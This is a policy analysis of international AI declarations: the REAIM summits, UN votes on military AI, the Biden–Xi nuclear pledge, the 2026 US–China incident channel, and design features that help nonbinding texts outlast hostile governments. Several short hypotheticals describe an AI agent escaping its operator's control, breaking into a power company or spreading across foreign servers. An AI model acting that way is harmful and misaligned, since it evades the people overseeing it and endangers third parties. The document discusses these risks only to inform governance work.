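### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has ended with a nonbinding text.

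| Summit | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 or more than 60, depending on the source | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

Sources disagree about whether China signed the 2023 text. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters story, implies that China signed neither of the earlier texts. But a Reuters story from the time, carried as the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, reported that China had signed in The Hague. The 2023 report is more likely to be right. It also says that China recommended working through the UN, which may help explain why it declined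 to sign the next text.

The United States stopped endorsing the REAIM texts after a change of president, but China stopped without any change of leader. The American change may therefore be due partly to pressures on both powers, such as a faster race to build military AI, and not only to the new president.

In refusing the 2026 text, the US administration seems to have objected more to joining such a text than to what it required. The text (REAIM, 2026) opens with the benefits of military AI, such as better protection of civilians. According to Dawn, its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". All of this is close to the Political Declaration, which the United States wrote.

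*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites several delegates who said that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, counted 40 endorsers later that month and thought it unclear whether there would be another summit. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Even 45 is at least a quarter fewer than in Seoul, and the United States is only one of the missing countries. No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, so this series of summits may have been easier to disrupt than the climate talks.

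But most governments with new leaders did endorse the 2026 text. Ten of the countries represented at Bletchley had changed leaders by the A Coruña summit, and all of them except the United States and Indonesia are on Spain's list of endorsers. None of the eight new leaders who endorsed it was hostile to the aims of the summit series, so their signatures mostly reflect agreement.

### Votes at the United Nations

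The American change of position is easiest to date from the UN General Assembly's annual votes on military AI, which Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) compare in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The United States supported the 2024 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons under Biden but opposed the new one in December 2025. The new resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia, North Korea, Israel, Belarus and Burundi also voted no, and China abstained.

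Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the change of administration, but also to rising geopolitical tension and objections to the wording. The 2025 resolution called for progress on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A government that opposes new rules has reason to resist that wording, whoever leads it.

The same day, the General Assembly adopted a second resolution, on military AI more broadly, by 167 votes to 5, with the United States again opposed. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored it, as they had its 2024 predecessor. Between the two votes, South Korea replaced a conservative president with his left-leaning rival but kept the policy. The resolution set up three days of informal talks in Geneva for June 2026, so part of the REAIM agenda can now be discussed at the UN without American support.

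The United States also stayed in the older expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In 2025 its diplomats argued that human control and judgment are useful guidance but that the laws of war do not already require them. They also gave initial support to a compromise, based on a Red Cross proposal, on what counts as a "lethal" weapon. An administration that votes against a declaration in New York can evidently still negotiate details in Geneva.

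### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election. Both governments reported, in matching sentences in their official summaries, that the two leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders signed nothing, and the pledge exists only in those summaries. Biden had nine weeks left in office, so keeping the American side of the pledge fell almost entirely to Trump.

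American officials had tried broader wording before. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The same administration removed this provision from the revised version. Similar wording returned in the Blueprint for Action in Seoul, which the United States endorsed and China did not.

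An AI system could read the radar data, conclude that missiles are on their way, and recommend a strike to a president who has a few minutes to choose. If the president gave the order, the Lima pledge would not be broken, because a human made the decision. The broader wording would also require human control over the analysis that informed the president.

The Lima pledge required little of the United States. The Pentagon had stated a broader version as policy in 2022, and in December 2024 Congress wrote a similar principle into the annual defence act. That act constrains a president who wants to automate nuclear decisions more than Biden's pledge to Xi does. China had not made the same commitment before, so the pledge was mainly useful for what it revealed about Chinese policy, and Xi, who made it, is still in office.

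Neither government seems to have renounced the pledge since, and neither has clearly repeated it. In his June 2025 report on military AI, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. The obvious occasion to repeat the pledge came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "peace declaration" in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions no clause on AI. The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

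The three leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces the sentence to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. He notes that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022, fifty-two days before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. Successive presidents can evidently repeat a nonbinding sentence for decades, but the repetition is weak evidence of what a government will do.

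Officials from both countries have since loosely echoed the Lima pledge. Nine days before the Shenzhen declaration, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected to exchange practices with China for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). Both were speaking of AI in general, so it would be a stretch to call either remark a reaffirmation, but the remarks are more consistent with the pledge than contrary to it. Outsiders could not detect a secret breach because both countries keep their nuclear command systems highly classified.

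### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May. Trump told reporters that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" and, when asked which, answered "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026)). Bessent was more specific, describing a protocol of best practices to keep the strongest models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026)). But The Next Web reported that the summit had produced no schedule, working group or signed text on AI.

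The September summit in Washington went further. Four days before Xi arrived at the White House for a state dinner, the officials who ran the trade talks had also discussed AI in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments then agreed on three things, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) sets out from their separate statements:

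- a channel for communicating about incidents that involve AI;
- a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session in November;
- a memorandum, still to be signed, on crisis communications between the two militaries.

The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi had also rebuffed calls from within the US tech industry to slow AI development.

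It is doubtful whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" it, and Trump said after meeting Xi there that the two had talked about superintelligence. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session by early December. This is probably evidence that none took place, because the Chinese commerce ministry did announce that the new Board of Trade had met for the first time on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If officials count the leaders' conversation as the session, they kept the date but did not hold the working-level talks they had described.

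Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In a speech the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Three days earlier, his administration had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

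### Whether the new talks continue the old ones

Biden's officials had also held a formal dialogue on AI with China, which met once, in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the Lima pledge. The talks under Trump look mostly like a fresh start. Bessent called the dialogue new, and the public statements about it don't cite the Geneva meeting or the Lima pledge. The Treasury led the Trump talks and attached them to trade negotiations, whereas diplomats and White House national security staff had led the American side in Geneva.

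Some things did carry over. Xi and many of his officials remained in office, so the Chinese side could remember what the Americans had offered before. An unofficial dialogue on AI and security between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also continued. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, described the dialogue's work as a model at the A Coruña summit. Its experts can pass ideas to whichever officials are in office. It is hard to say whether they influenced the 2026 channel, because crisis hotlines are an old and obvious idea.

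The 2026 talks would probably have happened without the pledges of 2023 and 2024. The two governments were already meeting about trade, alarm over Mythos that spring had made AI risk urgent in Washington, and neither side needed an earlier text to raise the subject.

### Why a narrow channel appeals to a government that rejects declarations

Trump, who did not sign the September Call, has objected to limits on AI development and to bodies that might supervise American companies. An incident channel creates neither and requires no company to change anything, and the White House can set one up without Congress.

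It also offers a benefit that a hostile president can see. Suppose an AI agent running on Chinese servers breaks into an American power company. Washington would have to decide quickly whether Beijing had ordered an attack or someone had lost control of the agent. A prompt message from Beijing could prevent a dangerous mistake, and Beijing would want the same if the agent were American. Bessent gave this reason when he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

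Bessent's protocol on non-state actors is similar. Neither country gains if a criminal group gets hold of a powerful model, so they can cooperate on this without either falling behind the other. He also said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk. An administration with this view can present a small agreement as a product of American strength, but it could hardly do so with a text inherited from Biden.

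Reagan set a Cold War precedent in 1987 when he agreed to create nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, despite having opposed the SALT II treaty. China's record with such communication channels is less encouraging. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The AI channel has the same weakness, because neither government has publicly accepted a duty to report anything. A government will be most tempted to stay silent about an incident that embarrasses it, such as the escape of a system its own military built. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. An agreed definition of an incident, or a published date for the dialogue, would be better evidence of a working arrangement than another statement in favour of guardrails.

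## Which design features would help a declaration survive a hostile government

In September 2026 Trump declined to sign the call for control of frontier AI but agreed to set up an incident channel with China. The channel offered him something he wanted, while the call asked for testing rules he opposed. A design feature helps a declaration survive a leader like that if it raises what the government would lose by dropping the text or lowers what it would gain. In the earlier worked example, the losses were cooperation from partners, support at home and useful offices. Drafters can do most about the offices, something about support at home, and least about partners, who rarely want to punish a country they rely on for access to leading developers.

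Hostile governments tend to stop acting on a nonbinding text without announcing it, so a design feature also has to protect against this kind of lapse. Some common proposals address only formal withdrawal.

### A legal basis and a budget for testing bodies

In 2025 Howard Lutnick renamed the American AI safety institute and changed its job without asking Congress, and a year later officials stopped its reports on AI models just as easily. If a statute had created the institute and listed its duties, changing those duties would have taken a vote in Congress. Staff and senators could also have cited the law to oppose the instruction to stop publishing.

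A bill that the House science committee advanced on 25 June would do part of this by putting the centre into law and authorising funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican, so the bill has some support within the president's own coalition. But Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate act each year. The bill also has many competitors. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September. Unless both chambers pass Obernolte's bill by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, it will have to be reintroduced.

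Judging by other American offices, a statute seems to protect an office's existence better than its staff or its freedom to report bad news. Congress created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office by law in 1983, but the defence secretary cut its staff roughly in half in 2025. The nuclear regulator, which also has a statutory basis, has lost much of its independence under Trump. A statute would protect more if it set a minimum number of staff, gave the director a fixed term and required the office to publish its findings by a certain date. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, does little of this. It lets the science minister run an AI safety institute but doesn't require one.

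### Shared functions in more than one country

The International AI Safety Report and the network of testing institutes both depend heavily on Britain. A hostile British government could disrupt both at once, so an obvious remedy is to share the work among more countries.

How the hosts divide the work matters more than how many there are. Suppose each of three host countries has an independent 30 percent chance of having a hostile government at any given time. If any one host could do the whole job alone, the work would stop only when all three were hostile, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. The true figure would be higher, because hostile governments tend to come to power around the same time. If each host did a different third of the job, the work would suffer whenever at least one was hostile, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, compared with 30 percent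 for a single host. Each host therefore needs its own copy of the data and methods, and enough money and authority to carry on alone.

The evidence is limited. Hungary and a private institute kept the Geneva Consensus Declaration going while the United States was outside it, and the secretariat moved to Washington soon after Hungary's government changed. The declaration's supporters found a new host in time, but relying on that is less reliable than having several hosts from the start.

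Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, propose a UN framework that would link regional centres and shared computing power. They want to widen access to AI and do not discuss hostile governments, but regional centres would also make the work less dependent on one government. The difficulty is funding, because, as they note, the UN gave its new annual dialogue on AI no new regular budget, and the dialogue relies on voluntary contributions from governments that may themselves change.

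Spreading the work across countries cannot replace something that only one country has. European governments stayed in the Iran nuclear deal but could not give Iran access to American banks. Similarly, nine other testing institutes could preserve the network's methods without the United States, but they would still need American companies' cooperation to test a model before its release.

### Services that a sceptical government wants

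The Trump administration resumed testing AI models in 2026 because it wanted to know how well they could carry out cyberattacks. This is the best evidence from AI policy that a useful service can survive a hostile government. It also shows how such a service can fail, because the administration kept only the part it wanted, moved it to the National Security Agency and made it secret. An international declaration would benefit only if a government had to take part in the declaration to get the service.

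The Kimberley Process is a nonbinding scheme that began in 2003 to keep diamonds that finance rebel groups off the market. Its members trade rough diamonds only with one another, so a country that leaves loses customers immediately. The scheme expelled the Republic of Congo in 2004 because it could not account for the origin of its exports. The country tightened its controls and returned in 2007.

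An AI declaration could offer members confidential alerts about dangerous capabilities, software flaws and escaped systems, but a threat to exclude the United States would not be credible for the most important alerts. If an AI agent were spreading across American servers, other governments would want the US government to know at once, even if it had left the declaration.

Mutual recognition of tests would be easier to withhold from a country that left. If members accepted one another's test results, a developer could test a model once and release it in every member country. A developer whose government left would have to repeat the tests abroad, which would give it a reason to lobby against leaving. Camelli and de Mooij suggest UN templates for mutual recognition between regulatory systems. Nobody has tried mutual recognition with tests for catastrophic risk, and it would have little value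 until several large markets required such tests.

### Pledges with dates, reports and reviews

Precise terms help mainly by making it visible when a government drops a promise, because a vague promise can lapse without anyone noticing. A checkable version of the Seoul pledge on institutes might read: "By 30 June 2027 each signatory will have an office with at least 20 staff able to test frontier models, and will publish its staff numbers every January." A new government could still close the office, but it could hardly claim to be keeping the promise.

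The uranium removals promised at the Nuclear Security Summits lasted largely because leaders finished them before leaving office. A declaration that asks for one-off actions, such as passing a law or publishing a set of tests, leaves a successor less to undo than one that asks for yearly effort. Survey experiments by Tingley and Tomz also suggest that foreign criticism hurts a government most when the government has visibly done part of what it promised.

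Regular reporting has done worse against hostile governments. The United States joined the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, a voluntary standard for publishing what oil and mining companies pay to governments, under Barack Obama in 2014. It left under Donald Trump in November 2017, saying the standard conflicted with American law. The reporting rules did not keep the United States in, though they may have forced it to leave openly. Even governments friendly to an agreement miss deadlines. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that national climate plans under the Paris Agreement were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September.

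Peer review, in which experts from other member countries judge a government's record, can have more effect when private companies act on the results. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks treat those countries as riskier. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and kept changing its laws to get off it, under prime ministers from rival parties. Neither party was hostile to the goal, since both wanted cheaper access to finance. AI has no obvious equivalent of the banks, although insurers and large customers might one day respond to reviews in a similar way.

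### What the US government must tell Congress

A legislature can defend a commitment only if it knows about it. A 2022 law requires the State Department to report nonbinding agreements to Congress only if they are likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy or if a senior member of either foreign affairs committee asks for them in writing.

The agency that negotiated the text is the first to judge its significance. A State Department rule in the Federal Register lists the factors, which include effects on budgets, state laws and the rights of Americans. It also favours new initiatives over "ongoing activities or cooperation". A declaration like Seoul's, which endorsed existing and ongoing efforts, could fall short on that factor. Bradley and colleagues fear that officials will read the law narrowly. Over three decades, a yearly State Department digest of significant legal developments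 mentioned only 112 formal nonbinding agreements, while Bradley and colleagues' own collection for the same period has more than 2,300.

The exemption for the military and intelligence agencies is also large. When Bradley and colleagues sued the Defense Department for its records, the department identified more than six thousand nonbinding agreements. The exemption matters more for AI now that the National Security Agency leads the testing of American models, because any arrangement it makes with foreign testers would probably be exempt.

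Compliance with the reporting rules has been mediocre. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, found that the State Department reported 311 binding and nonbinding agreements between October 2023 and March 2025. It reported 90 of them late, including 25 percent of the nonbinding ones and 30 percent of the binding ones. It also missed the 120-day deadline for publishing texts online about half the time. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, counts 88 nonbinding texts among the 311 and thinks that reporting has worsened since the audit period ended. Hollis, who worked in the department's treaty office, blames incentives, since officials build careers by negotiating agreements and get no credit for reporting them.

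The duty to report arises when officials conclude a text and when it takes effect, but GAO lists no duty to report that the government has stopped acting on it. For a declaration that a new government dislikes, this is the more serious gap. Congress could add such a duty with little effort by requiring the State Department to report each year which nonbinding texts the United States no longer follows. A hostile administration might ignore this too, but it would then be breaking a statute.

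Other countries have moved slowly. Spanish law has required a public register of nonbinding agreements since 2014, but Spain still had not set one up by 2023. In Switzerland, a dispute over the migration compact led the government to promise to consult parliament more often about such texts.

### Laws that carry the content

If a country writes a declaration's commitments into law, a new government has to change the law as well as ignore the declaration. Bradley and colleagues cite American banking regulators, who wrote rules based on the nonbinding Basel Accords on bank capital, and Congress, which passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act in 2003 to apply the Kimberley Process. The act has remained in force under every president since. Regulators' rules are easier to stop than statutes. American regulators proposed the last part of the Basel rules in July 2023, the banks fought it, and it was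 still unfinished when Trump returned to office.

Four laws now cover some of what the Bletchley and Seoul participants said they wanted:

- The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. No single government can repeal it. The European Commission would have to propose the change, and the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, would have to agree.
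- South Korea's parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, twelve days after impeaching the conservative president. The law took effect under his left-leaning successor and sets safety duties for very large models, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.
- California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.
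- New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

None of these laws clearly resulted from the declarations. The Commission proposed the EU law before the Bletchley Declaration. California's publication rule resembles what companies promised at Seoul, but several of those companies were already publishing such policies. The laws are better evidence that putting a declaration's content into statute protects it than that declarations lead to legislation.

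A hostile national government can still attack a US state's law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the ban would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models", while federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

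The draft would put catastrophic risk into national law for the first time, and a future president could not repeal it alone. But the federal government would enforce it, and a hostile administration could do so weakly while the states were unable to act. A federal law that set a minimum and let states go further would avoid this problem, though developers dislike following several sets of rules. Both parties are interested in the subject. The top Democrat on the Senate commerce committee has published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

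In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California insurance law because it conflicted with the president's foreign policy, as set out in a binding agreement. Bradley and colleagues warn that a court could conceivably find such a policy in a nonbinding agreement too. A president could then cite a new declaration promoting AI development to argue against state safety laws.

### Notice periods and stated reasons

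A notice period gives partners time to prepare and domestic opponents of withdrawal time to object. It can also keep a commitment in force past the next election, as the Paris Agreement's rules did by one day in 2020. If a president gives notice on the first day of a four-year term, a four-month notice period delays withdrawal for a twelfth of the term, and a one-year period delays it for a quarter. The first American withdrawal from Paris took nearly the whole term only because the agreement barred notice for its first three years.

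Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal from a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train AI models. The reasoning is specific to such a cap. If a country outside the treaty got enough chips to match the leading members and started building a data centre, members could leave in time to keep their lead, because the fastest such project so far took about four months. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements whose notice periods Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so most of them require longer notice. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would include no right to withdraw.

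A longer notice period would do little harm in a declaration, because a declaration doesn't cap anything and members would not need to leave quickly. It would also do less good than in a binding treaty. Hollis points out that governments can usually end a nonbinding text immediately, and a notice clause in such a text would itself be nonbinding. A notice period also doesn't prevent a government from abandoning its commitments before it formally leaves. Trump stopped carrying out the American climate plan in 2017, more than three years before the US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect.

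Many arms treaties also require a withdrawing state to name the "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* accepts that the state judges its own reasons, but argues that it must do so in good faith. The requirement has not stopped any state from leaving. North Korea gave reasons for leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but other members disputed whether it had left lawfully. A written reason might matter slightly more in a democracy, where the government's opponents can quote it once the facts change.

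An expiry date may matter more than the notice period. Finke's treaty would end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing it or extended it by two years. Any five-year period includes an American presidential election, and a hostile president could let the treaty expire by doing nothing. If the agreement continued until members voted to end it, doing nothing would keep it formally in place. Drafters could also address lapsed participation by listing as inactive any member that failed to report for two years in a row.

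### Turning the declaration into a treaty

Officials who make international agreements think binding ones are harder to drop. An official at the American nuclear regulator told Bradley and colleagues that a binding text "provides greater emphasis on the commitment". When George W. Bush offered Vladimir Putin a nonbinding deal on cutting nuclear weapons, Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to make sure the United States was committed. A vote in the legislature also shows partners how much support the promise has beyond the leader who made it.

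Galbraith (2018) described leaving international agreements as legally easy for American presidents but politically difficult when the agreement was important. At that time, Trump had not withdrawn from any treaty that the Senate had approved. He has since left two arms treaties and given notice of withdrawal from the UN climate convention, so the political barrier is now lower. Domestic rules on withdrawal could partly replace that barrier. A South African court, for example, ruled that the government needed parliament's approval to leave the International Criminal Court.

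The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in 2024 that is open for signature. Britain, the EU and the United States, then under Joe Biden, signed it that September. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and the United States has not ratified it. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security and lets each member decide how to apply it to private companies. A member can leave with about three months' notice. Ratifying the treaty would bind governments to little of what they discussed at Bletchley.

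A very different proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of systems far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, used about four times that.
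2. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
3. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
4. Members also restrict research that would make more capable systems possible with less computing power.

Inspection would give each side something to lose. If the United States left, it would no longer know what China was training, and the agreement would no longer restrict China. That might deter a president who feared a race, but not one who expected to win it. The agreement would also be extremely deep by the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, so it would need strong enforcement. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist today and propose reaching the full agreement in stages.

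### Fewer signatures or weaker promises

Most of these features make a declaration harder to sign. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which promised little, while nine countries had joined the more specific Paris Call soon after its launch.

Losing signatories matters most when they have most of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The United States and China together have roughly 90 percent of it. Suppose that a weak text signed by both improves safety practice by one unit across the infrastructure it covers, which is a worldwide average of 0.9 units. A strong text signed by every other country would cover the remaining 10 percent, and would have to improve practice there by nine units to achieve as much. This calculation understates the effect of strong texts, because the EU's rules also bind American developers that sell in Europe. Even so, a strong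 declaration without either country would probably achieve little unless its members turned it into laws that also bind foreign developers.

Drafters have some ways around the problem. Withdrawal clauses can make states more willing to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that a clause assures each state that it can leave if circumstances change, and a long notice period assures it that others cannot leave suddenly. Governments can also start with a weak agreement and tighten it later. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010), weak agreements often grow more constraining. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer mostly promised research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. American competition officials told Bradley and colleagues that they use nonbinding agreements to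 build trust before making binding ones. The AI summit texts have so far become weaker on severe risk, with New Delhi's weaker than Bletchley's.

Narrowing the terms can also keep a hostile government involved, but it can defeat the declaration's purpose. The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebel movements against legitimate governments. Many governments could accept that definition, but it leaves out abuses by governments themselves, and attempts to widen it have failed. American testing policy narrowed in a similar way in June 2026, when the president's order covered cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control.

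An incident channel could survive a hostile government if drafters defined its subject carefully. Such a government might accept a duty to report any AI system that escapes its operator's control and reaches another country's networks, because it would want the same warning from others. That duty is narrow, but it covers one of the catastrophic risks named at Bletchley. A channel limited to "cyber incidents" would probably miss early signs of that risk.

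### Should an elected government keep its predecessor's pledge?

Most of these proposals assume that it should be hard for a new government to drop a declaration. Many people would dispute that, including some who care about AI risk.

One reason to hold a successor to the pledge is that other people relied on it. If Britain builds a testing programme around American data because an American president promised to share it, and the next president breaks that promise, this harms people who could not vote in the American election. A country whose promises expire with each leader will also get less in return for them, which hurts its own later governments. Voters accept similar limits when new governments inherit treaties, debts and contracts. The argument is strongest for severe risks, because four years of looser rules might do harm that no later government could reverse.

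One argument against holding a new government to a declaration is that it usually has only one leader's consent behind it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, writes of the American reporting law that "transparency is not the same as consent". The Iran deal took effect under US law even though majorities in both houses of Congress voted against it, which weakens the case that a president's word should bind the next one. Presidents often choose a nonbinding text because they couldn't get a binding one approved, so treating it as binding afterwards would reward them for avoiding the vote. A Swiss parliamentary committee had the same worry when it asked about the "creeping weakening" of parliament's rights. The next government may also have better information, particularly about a technology that changes as fast as AI.

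The principle also applies to commitments that its supporters dislike. Anyone who thinks the Bletchley Declaration should have bound Trump has to explain why the Geneva Consensus Declaration on abortion should not have bound Biden. Appealing to the subject's importance doesn't settle this, because both sides think their subject is important enough.

The critics seem right that a successor should be free to drop a text that one leader signed alone, and features that only make this more difficult are hard to defend. A successor has a stronger obligation to keep a commitment if a legislature has approved it, or if other countries have taken burdensome steps because of it. Some features constrain an elected government much less. A duty to announce a withdrawal, explain it and give partners time to adjust leaves the decision to elected officials. Useful services and open reporting are also easy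 to defend, since they give a new government reasons to continue without taking away its choice.

### How much evidence there is for each feature

In the table, "tested" means that a hostile government has encountered the feature, in AI or in another field. "Indirect" means that the evidence comes from similar institutions or friendlier governments, and "speculative" means that the support is mainly argument. The rating describes the amount of evidence, so a tested feature may have failed.

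| Feature | Evidence | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and budget for testing bodies | Indirect | Statutes keep offices open, and Congress kept funding the American centre | Officials can still cut staff and stop reports |
| Shared functions in several countries | Indirect | The Geneva declaration survived by changing hosts | Works only if each host can continue alone |
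| Services a sceptical government wants | Tested | The United States returned to testing in 2026 | The government can keep the service and drop the rest |
| Dated, one-off pledges | Indirect | Governments that finished early left successors little to undo | Few AI safety measures are one-off |
| Regular public reporting | Tested | The United States left one reporting scheme and skipped its climate report | Makes a lapse visible but doesn't prevent it |
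| Peer review | Indirect | Pakistan kept reforming under rival parties | Depends on banks or others acting on the result |
| Reports to the legislature | Indirect | About 30 percent of American reports were late | Doesn't cover the end of a commitment |
| National, regional or state law | Tested | State climate laws outlasted two federal exits | National governments can override state laws |
| Notice periods | Tested for treaties, speculative for declarations | Delayed the first Paris exit but not the change in policy | No effect on lapse |
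| Stated reasons for exit | Tested for treaties, speculative for declarations | Have stopped no one | The leaving state judges its own reasons |
| Conversion into an ordinary treaty | Tested | Adds warning time, but many governments have left | Fewer countries join |
| Verified agreement limiting AI training | Speculative | Arms treaties suggest that inspection can help | Lacks political support |
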